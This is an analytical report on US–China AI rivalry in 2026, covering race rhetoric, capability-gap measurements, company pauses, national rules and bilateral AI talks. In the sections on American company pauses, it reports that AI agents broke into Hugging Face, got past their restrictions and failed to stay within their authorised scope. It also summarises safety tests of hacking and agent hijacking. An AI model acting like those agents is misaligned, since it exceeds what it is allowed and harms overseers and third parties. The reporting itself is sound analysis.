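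Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and paid for some of the research that shaped the Biden administration's policy. The connection hardly weakens the article, because it criticises the funder's own circle.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how the race became an argument against safety rules. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" because a country gives up oversight in the hope that AI dominance will make it secure. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

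Abiri says sacrificing safety rules for speed makes sense only if the lead a country gains lasts, the rules seriously slow innovation, and going faster without them makes the country safer. On the first assumption, he cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is a good reason to doubt that a few months of faster, deregulated development would give a country a lasting advantage. But someone who believes in a decisive breakthrough could reply that when the gap is so small, a few months might decide who reaches it first.

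Abiri's case is weaker on the burden of rules, because much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation. Rules for cleaner cars are only loosely comparable to a test that might delay a frontier model by half a year. He is more persuasive about security. If governments drop their safeguards, attackers get better tools for disinformation and cyberattacks, and later perhaps for biological weapons, whichever country is ahead. Each government then points to the other's speed as a reason to drop more safeguards.

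Americans may still be right to worry about China. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems. Chinese models are also close behind by the critics' own numbers, with Graylin putting the gap at 2% or 3% on benchmarks. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means copying their abilities by training on their answers. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that when the White House made a similar charge in April, China's foreign ministry said there was no evidence for it.

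Military use is also a reasonable worry. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the army. That was a fair point against export controls that officials justified by military links, but it does not rule out military use. An army can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else, and in the United States civilian companies such as Scale AI already work for the Pentagon. Chinese scholars also take the subject seriously. A collection from Tsinghua University, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ("AI development, applications and governance in China and the United States"), includes an essay on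 how the two countries compete and cooperate in military AI.

An American can therefore have good reasons to see China as a military and commercial rival in AI without believing that it is racing to superintelligence. Ordinary rivals can still reach agreements, but a government that expects to lose everything if its rival builds superintelligence first has little reason to wait for an agreement.

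Describing AI as a race has also made it harder for people in China to argue for caution. Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very difficult for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### Chinese suspicions of American warnings

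Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay by attacking its motives. On 14 September, two days after he published it, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Chen did not mention Amodei, and The Business Times found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing of the two essays. But Chen made a similar accusation in general terms. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that "certain countries" use national security as a pretext for blacklists, technology controls and closed systems that keep others away from advanced technology.

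The best evidence for this suspicion is what the United States has done. Sinocism's *US "seriously distorts and exaggerates China's measures"?* quotes commerce ministry spokeswoman He Yongqian as saying in October 2025 that Washington was pressing other countries to join in "suppressing and containing China" through its chip controls. She was also defending China's own export controls on rare earths, so she was not really objecting to export controls in general. Chinese engineers also notice when they lose access to American tools. The technicians the Lingua Sinica writer met were still using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, although it was not officially available in China.

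On export controls, the Chinese suspicion is largely correct. The Biden administration wanted to slow Chinese AI, and some people who helped design its policy had earlier worked on catastrophic risk. The Cairo Review describes how researchers first discussed limiting computing power to prevent anyone from misusing AI. In 2021 and 2022 the discussion turned towards China. A Chinese observer of this shift could easily conclude that safety had always been an excuse.

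That conclusion doesn't follow, because many of the warnings are older than the export controls and some warned against a race with China. In 2017 Amodei said that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review contrasts this with his later support for beating China to AGI. It is fair to criticize his change of mind, but his warning came before the export controls, so it can't have been a cover for them.

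The angriest response came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, in a personal blog post on 13 September that spread widely in China. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make calculations run fast on a chip, and he expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. He wrote that AI could lead either to a society where everybody shares the wealth or to one, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control the best AI and most people have only weak versions.

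Liu is afraid of what AI will do, but he doesn't think he can stop it. If he worked more slowly or even sabotaged a training run, he wrote, other companies would build their models anyway and end his career in the same way. Labenz heard the same reasoning in Berkeley, but about China rather than rival companies. Liu's answer is to make powerful AI cheap and open to everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

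Most commenters on Liu's blog and on two popular Chinese websites supported him. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. Several large media outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek didn't endorse the post, but hadn't asked Liu to remove it by 18 September.

This was a marked change from a year earlier. After talking with Tse, Labenz had the impression that people in Chinese AI were much less afraid of America than Americans were of China. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese engineers used to see their American counterparts as colleagues who shared their mixture of idealism and business sense, and are furious to discover that some of those Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War.

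Political analysts in Beijing make a different mistake, according to ChinaTalk. They read the same papers and posts as their American counterparts, but they use company accounts and opinion polls to explain what Americans do, and they expect to find a coordinated plot. They often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how much Americans quarrel with each other. The ChinaTalk writer once explained Amodei's views to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. Amodei believes that democracy is better than autocracy and that AI will bring enormous power, so democracies should stay ahead. The man found this almost too simple to believe and asked if that was all.

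Some Chinese scholars take American beliefs about superintelligence seriously. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng describes the United States as pursuing, almost as a religious quest, a moment when machines surpass people, while fearing that China will get there first. He says China has chosen a more practical course. Sheehan and Graylin tell Americans something similar. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, is less convinced that China's course is practical. In her introduction to the translation, she writes that Xi has a "no less messianic" belief that AI can fix all of China's problems.

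### One essay, two readings

Each of the main proposals in Amodei's essay could look like caution to some readers and strategy to others.

| What Amodei proposed | As caution | As strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with China on the pace of AI | No country can make AI safe by slowing down alone | China should stop catching up while it is still behind |
| Continued limits on selling advanced chips to China | A longer lead gives American companies time to be careful | The limits would keep China behind during the slowdown and after it |
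| Coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies | It is easiest to begin with governments that trust each other | A club without China would write the rules |

*Global Times* was right that the essay contained measures against China. Amodei openly wanted to keep China behind, writing that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". But the newspaper was wrong to treat his concern about AI as a disguise for that wish, because he can fear both what AI will do and what China would do with it. The man in ChinaTalk's story had similar trouble believing that somebody could hold both views.

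This also explains why the essay was unlikely to change anybody's mind in Beijing. Suppose a Chinese official thinks it 80% likely that an American company head mainly wants to hold China back, and 20% likely that he mainly fears AI. (The numbers are invented.) If both kinds of person are equally likely to write such an essay, reading it should leave the official's estimate unchanged. An offer to give up chip controls in return for a joint slowdown would be more informative. If someone who mainly feared AI were four times as likely to make that offer as someone who mainly wanted to hold China back, the official's 80% should fall to 50%. But someone who feared both AI and China might never make the offer, even if he sincerely wanted to slow down.

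Americans have a similar difficulty with China's open models. At a Chinese foreign ministry press conference before the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese state television reporter asked about claims that China was using the event to win over poorer countries and gain dominance in AI, and mentioned an article in *The Economist* that called Chinese open-source AI a trap (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). Di's essay would give such critics plenty of support, since he urges China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI. But the researchers the Lingua Sinica writer met liked open release mainly because it let others build on their work and because they would be unknown without it. The talk of national influence came from people in policy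 and communications. Liu's idealism about open models and Di's plan for using them can both be genuine, as can Amodei's two fears.

### How good the evidence is

No published survey appears to have asked experts in both countries what they think the other side intends. The available accounts rely on interviews, visits and official documents, all of which can mislead.

Interviews are the most common source, and the specialists interviewed come from a small circle. Thompson spent two weeks questioning a dozen experts and found that Chorzempa disagreed with most of the others about Chinese ambitions. But the four people he quotes on how China sees AGI all work for Western organisations. Sheehan is a source for both Thompson and Transformer, and a co-author of Graylin's wrote the Cairo Review article. When these people agree, it is partly because they have been talking to each other. Labenz,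 who drew broad conclusions from his interview with Tse, admits that he has never been to China.

Laboratory visits let outsiders hear from people who don't give speeches. The Lingua Sinica writer's group visited more than ten companies in nine days, but usually met only a few people at each, sometimes in conference rooms where it was harder to ask difficult questions. When the writer asked a well-known Chinese policy expert whether open-source AI was a concern, the expert paused and said no, despite having just told the group that Chinese safety researchers worried about individuals driving frontier AI forward. People spoke more freely over pizza or late at night, but a few frank conversations can't establish what a company with hundreds of employees intends.

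The reaction to Liu's post is even harder to interpret. The people who comment on an engineer's blog are not a representative sample of Chinese researchers, and censors may remove comments they don't like. Liu cut short a sentence about communism and joked that it might not get past the censors. The sympathetic coverage shows that the authorities tolerated his view of Anthropic, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues share that view.

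Official documents are easier to check, and the AI+ plan does not mention AGI. But a published plan tells officials and companies what to work on, and would not include a secret programme. Word searches can also mislead when one phrase covers both a useful industrial tool and a machine that surpasses people. Chen's essay, which Cowhig translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), calls for an "application-oriented approach", which supports Sheehan and Tse. But Chen also calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers and wants to mobilise the whole nation's resources for it, which an American hawk could quote just as fairly. The government has not gathered the country's chips into one project, and this is better evidence of its intentions than either passage, because a project of that size would be hard to hide.

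## The capability gap and what laboratories and governments have done

On most tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The United States would lose some of that lead if it slowed down alone. Companies in both countries have held models back for safety reasons, usually for a few weeks, but their governments have given up much less.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

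Testers express the gap in months by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the time between their releases. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks (sets of test problems) from five fields, and calculated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each problem from the results. The chance that a model solves a problem depends only on the difference between these two scores, and a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving the same problem.

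DeepSeek's model scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a problem that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The closest American match for DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, because the company had reported different tests. In three mathematics contests, every model CAISI compared scored at least 90%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. China Daily, a state newspaper, claims that the gap has shrunk to around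 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret because public tests can understate the gap, and a few percentage points mean little on a test where every leading model scores close to 100%.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not simply pick the ones where DeepSeek had done badly.

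Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country, but most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025. These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch equates the four months with 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, is wide enough to include both GPT models' scores.

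For a disaster caused by misuse, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests of two Chinese models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

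The institute concluded that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because its model did worse on the network than an American model that was seven months older and had not been the best hacking model of its time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as a model from February 2026, which is consistent with the British result for short tasks.

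UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether Chinese models would soon match the leap in hacking ability that two American models had made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not match that leap, although in July it beat the best American models at building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American institutes jointly tested its ability to attack the Chrome browser's code and published the results a week after its launch. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

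| Published | Tester | What the tester compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | About 6 months |
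| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The testers use different methods, so the table can't show whether the gap is growing. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might reach nine months because of export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival model's answers).

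The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its more speculative estimates for two American models are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well with less than a tenth of the compute. It scored slightly better than Grok 4 with about an eighty-sixth. Evidently, a shortage of chips doesn't stop a follower from reaching a level others have already reached.

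### Why a six-month lead does not buy six months of waiting

A follower's speed depends partly on what the leader does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries improve by one step a month and the leader is six steps ahead. If the leader stops improving and the follower keeps its pace, they draw level after six months. But copying is usually faster than inventing. If the leader keeps selling access to its best model, the follower can train on that model's answers and might cover two steps a month, drawing level after three months. After that it has nobody to copy. If it can manage only half a step a month by itself, it will need another year to get six steps ahead, so the two countries will have swapped places fifteen months after the leader stopped.

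The effect of a pause also depends on when the leader stops. A company that delays training a new model delays everyone who would have copied it, but a pause after release mainly helps the others catch up. UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A leader that stopped would not lengthen that period, because the followers would still be working towards a level it had already reached.

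Published tests also leave out unreleased models. When an American laboratory holds back its best model, the measured gap understates its lead. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

### Could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The "extra year or two" he hopes to gain is longer than any gap in the table, so by his own reasoning the United States couldn't take that much time alone. It would need a longer lead or China's cooperation, and he recommends seeking both.

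David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thinks the US must avoid even a small slowdown from what he considers excessive regulation. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that he drew this conclusion from the launch of Kimi K3. The launch was weak evidence, since the model's rankings measured its coding and later tests found it far behind at hacking. Still, Sacks is right that a long delay could erase a lead of a few months.

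Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that a longer lead would change anybody's mind. People in Washington told her they wanted stricter export controls and better defences against distillation so that the US could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that this demand comes from a fear of losing to China, and that better test results don't reduce that fear. One way to widen the gap, advancing American AI through recursive self-improvement, would speed up some of the research that worries people most.

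This is a strong objection to any promise to slow down later. American officials could answer it by naming the lead at which they would slow down and a body to measure it. Without such a number, they can use "get ahead first" to justify going faster whatever the gap is.

### Pauses and shelved models at American companies

A pause is good evidence of caution if the company gives something up to make it, if it covers risky work inside the laboratory as well as products, and if it lasts until the company has dealt with the danger. A pause for commercial reasons would tend to end when a competitor released something better.

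Anthropic moved away from pausing in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was an open concession to competition, and it made Anthropic's caution depend on a lead that competitors can shorten.

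After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic, which had found break-ins of its own, halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pauses slowed both companies and covered internal work. But both had just learned that they couldn't reliably contain their models, and carrying on would have exposed them to more break-ins and lawsuits, so the pauses show caution about a danger to the companies as well as to the public.

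OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got past its restrictions. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back even though Anthropic, its closest rival, had launched Claude Opus 5.5 the same month.

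This is probably the clearest case of costly caution by an American company in 2026, though a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and a legal risk. To separate these motives, it would help to know whether OpenAI kept using the model internally and whether it kept the model off the market after competitors had released better ones.

### What American governments have required

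The White House accord of 29 September asked less of companies. The Associated Press described it as a promise by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord could still support caution if the auditors are allowed to examine unreleased models and publish their findings. Otherwise, it mainly gives the companies and the administration an argument against stricter laws.

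The White House also has a voluntary programme that reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the programme doesn't appear to cover open-weight models. The binding rules come from the states. California's 2025 law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. These laws are cautious, but neither limits how capable a model may be.

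Limits on who may use American technology are harder to classify. In June 2026, new limits cut foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model. Restricting users by country has more to do with rivalry or national security than with safety, because a safety rule would sort users by what they are likely to do with a model. Caution could still have been a motive, since a company that knows its users can keep a dangerous tool from criminals. The limits also helped a Chinese competitor. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), which names no author, describes how Zhipu advertised its open model as one that no government or company could switch off. Users who switched to it got a model whose safeguards they could remove.

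On 16 November the Trump administration announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump met Xi three days later and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. The restrictions reflect both competition and a genuine worry about China's armed forces. Washington could make them part of a cautious policy by using the longer lead to slow its own laboratories, but it has announced no plan to do so.

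The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was good at many tasks but weak at hacking. A model trained on another model's answers learns little about questions that model refuses to answer. If this explanation is right, safeguards on American models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to companies that copy those models. Defences against distillation serve both safety and profit, so a company with either motive would build them.

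### Chinese rules on release

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register chatbots that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Graylin's figure of 700 or 800 checked models refers to this system. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that they should not answer.

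China's system mainly controls speech, with some consumer protection. It exempts research that doesn't offer a service to the public, so a laboratory can train a powerful hacking model and use it internally without this assessment. That exemption suits a rule about speech, which depends on the audience, but a rule about dangerous capabilities would apply to a model wherever it ran. The same procedure would become a safety measure if the regulator added tests for hacking or biological weapons and refused to register models that failed.

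Chinese rules on AI that imitates people took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents because of them. The rules limit a particular use of AI, and probably reflect both concern for users and the government's usual wish to control the content AI gives them.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* comes closer to addressing the fears of the scientists who signed the international statements. Its second version, from September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and the risk that AI will help people acquire weapons of mass destruction. But the framework is guidance, and companies lose nothing by agreeing with it. The framework would be better evidence of caution if the government had delayed a model because of it.

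### Company promises and how models behave

Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to American ones. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments in December 2024 that included safety teams and tests. Zhipu had also signed the international commitments made in Seoul that May, under which a company promises not to develop or release a model if it can't keep the risks below a threshold. This promise is much like the pledge that Anthropic later dropped.

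Neither American nor Chinese companies scored well in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the American companies xAI and Meta received a D, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and probably grades strictly. Its index also gives credit for published policies, which Chinese companies have had less reason to write in English. The grades suggest that the difference between the best and worst American companies is about as large as the difference between the countries.

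Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests when the user stated a malicious purpose, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks when no malicious purpose was stated. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. None of the publicly known tricks for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. Zhipu had evidently done some safety work, but not enough to stop a patient attacker.

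### Open release and a two-week delay

Open release is mostly a competitive strategy, though some engineers have idealistic reasons for it. It wins users for companies that have fewer chips to serve them, and it shows little caution about misuse. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, but this alone doesn't show caution either, because a company can charge more for a model that nobody can copy. Alibaba was already offering Qwen3-Max only through its own service in September 2025.

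Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is better evidence. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Zhipu writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. A limit on very large training runs might therefore have missed the new danger.

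The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then released the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their best hacking models. The delay also has a commercial explanation, because a model too dangerous to release immediately is an attractive product, and Zhipu published its high scores on hacking tests. To tell caution from advertising, one would need to know what the partners found, whether Zhipu changed the model as a result, and whether any finding would have persuaded it not to release the weights.

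Two weeks was too short to prevent misuse. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Anyone who had downloaded the model could try to do the same.

China probably did not refuse to buy Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 out of caution, although the refusal is the one act that might look like a deliberate slowdown, since fewer chips mean smaller training runs. The refusal protected Chinese chipmakers and may also have been a bargaining tactic. Beijing's protest in November 2026, when Washington moved to block Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad, is evidence against a safety motive. A government that wanted less computing power for safety's sake would also have limited domestic chip production.

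## Talks between governments and between experts

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, and their governments gave different accounts of what the two men had agreed about AI. Official talks on AI had begun two and a half years earlier. Since then, the two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they haven't agreed to slow AI development.

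### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published separate summaries. The White House said the American delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said the Chinese delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Jake Sullivan, formerly Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting was the first of its kind. It produced no significant results, but the delegations identified areas of risk that needed more work. The governments held no second round before Biden left office.

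In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan says this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing to this one meant openly departing from the position of Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the statement as an achievement, but it is better evidence of Chinese intentions than a promise China could have made without disagreeing with Russia.

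In practice the statement restrains very little. A president could receive an AI-generated warning of incoming missiles, with a few minutes to decide and no time to check it. If the president then ordered a nuclear strike, a human would still have made the decision. The statement doesn't limit AI in early warning or military planning, and neither country can check whether the other is complying.

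### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that both governments have repeated at every meeting since. Its meaning for AI was vague. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, calls the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

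The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believed there would be no discussions on AI if China were leading. He wanted to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then spread them to the rest of the world. Chinese state media and commentators, as summarised by Asia Times (2026), said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July.

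Both explanations make the people who give them look good. Bessent's is also worrying because it makes American interest in talks depend on a lead of only a few months. By his reasoning, Washington would stop talking if China caught up, which is when the race would be closest.

AI came up again in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks three days before Xi arrived in Washington. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end, without details. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

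### Two texts of the Washington agreement

The White House published its fact sheet on Xi's visit shortly before midnight on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry posted its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), about seven hours later. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House text.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
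|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no agreement about names |
| Dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, to exchange views on risks and benefits | China–US AI Dialogue, with the same purpose |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
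| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated talks among the United States, Russia and China | Not mentioned |

Apart from the name, the sentences on AI match so closely that negotiators probably settled them beforehand. On other subjects, the wording differs where the governments disagree. The American text says the leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese text says Iran "should honor its commitment" not to develop one. Readers can therefore reasonably treat the dialogue and the channel as real agreements, and the new name as an American claim.

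Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that when journalists asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it, a spokesperson said China "respects the US side's wording". That reply neither accepts nor rejects the term. The difference in wording between the two texts could matter in an emergency. If "super intelligence" means AI in general, both texts describe the same channel. But someone reading the American text literally could argue that it covers only systems far beyond human ability, which would exclude every incident so far.

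Chinese officials also claimed slightly more than either text contains. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang described a shared aim but no specific action, so it's hard to see what would count as breaking the agreement.

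The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "an important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. These positions are compatible while officials only exchange views, but they would conflict if anyone proposed opening the channel to other countries or placing it under an international body.

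Bessent's list of possible topics is more promising. It includes AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Scientists from both countries emphasised the same dangers in London earlier in 2026, and the governments could cooperate on them without first agreeing on the UN's role.

### Shenzhen, military decisions and "minimum guardrails"

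On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation in New York, that he expected the next summit to bring an exchange between the two governments on how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. The September texts had mentioned neither testing before release nor human control. An exchange of methods is still much less than a shared standard, because neither country would have to use the other's tests or hold back a model that failed them.

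Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In an interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement that nobody had announced. He gave three versions of it, which differ in meaning: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human being involved.

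Some ships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The first version would prohibit these guns, and the others would probably allow them. If the promise covers only the start of an operation, a general could approve an attack and let AI choose every target afterwards. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 statement, because an officer who watches a screen and never intervenes is arguably involved.

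The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes the official news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi's appeal does not single out weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does report one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

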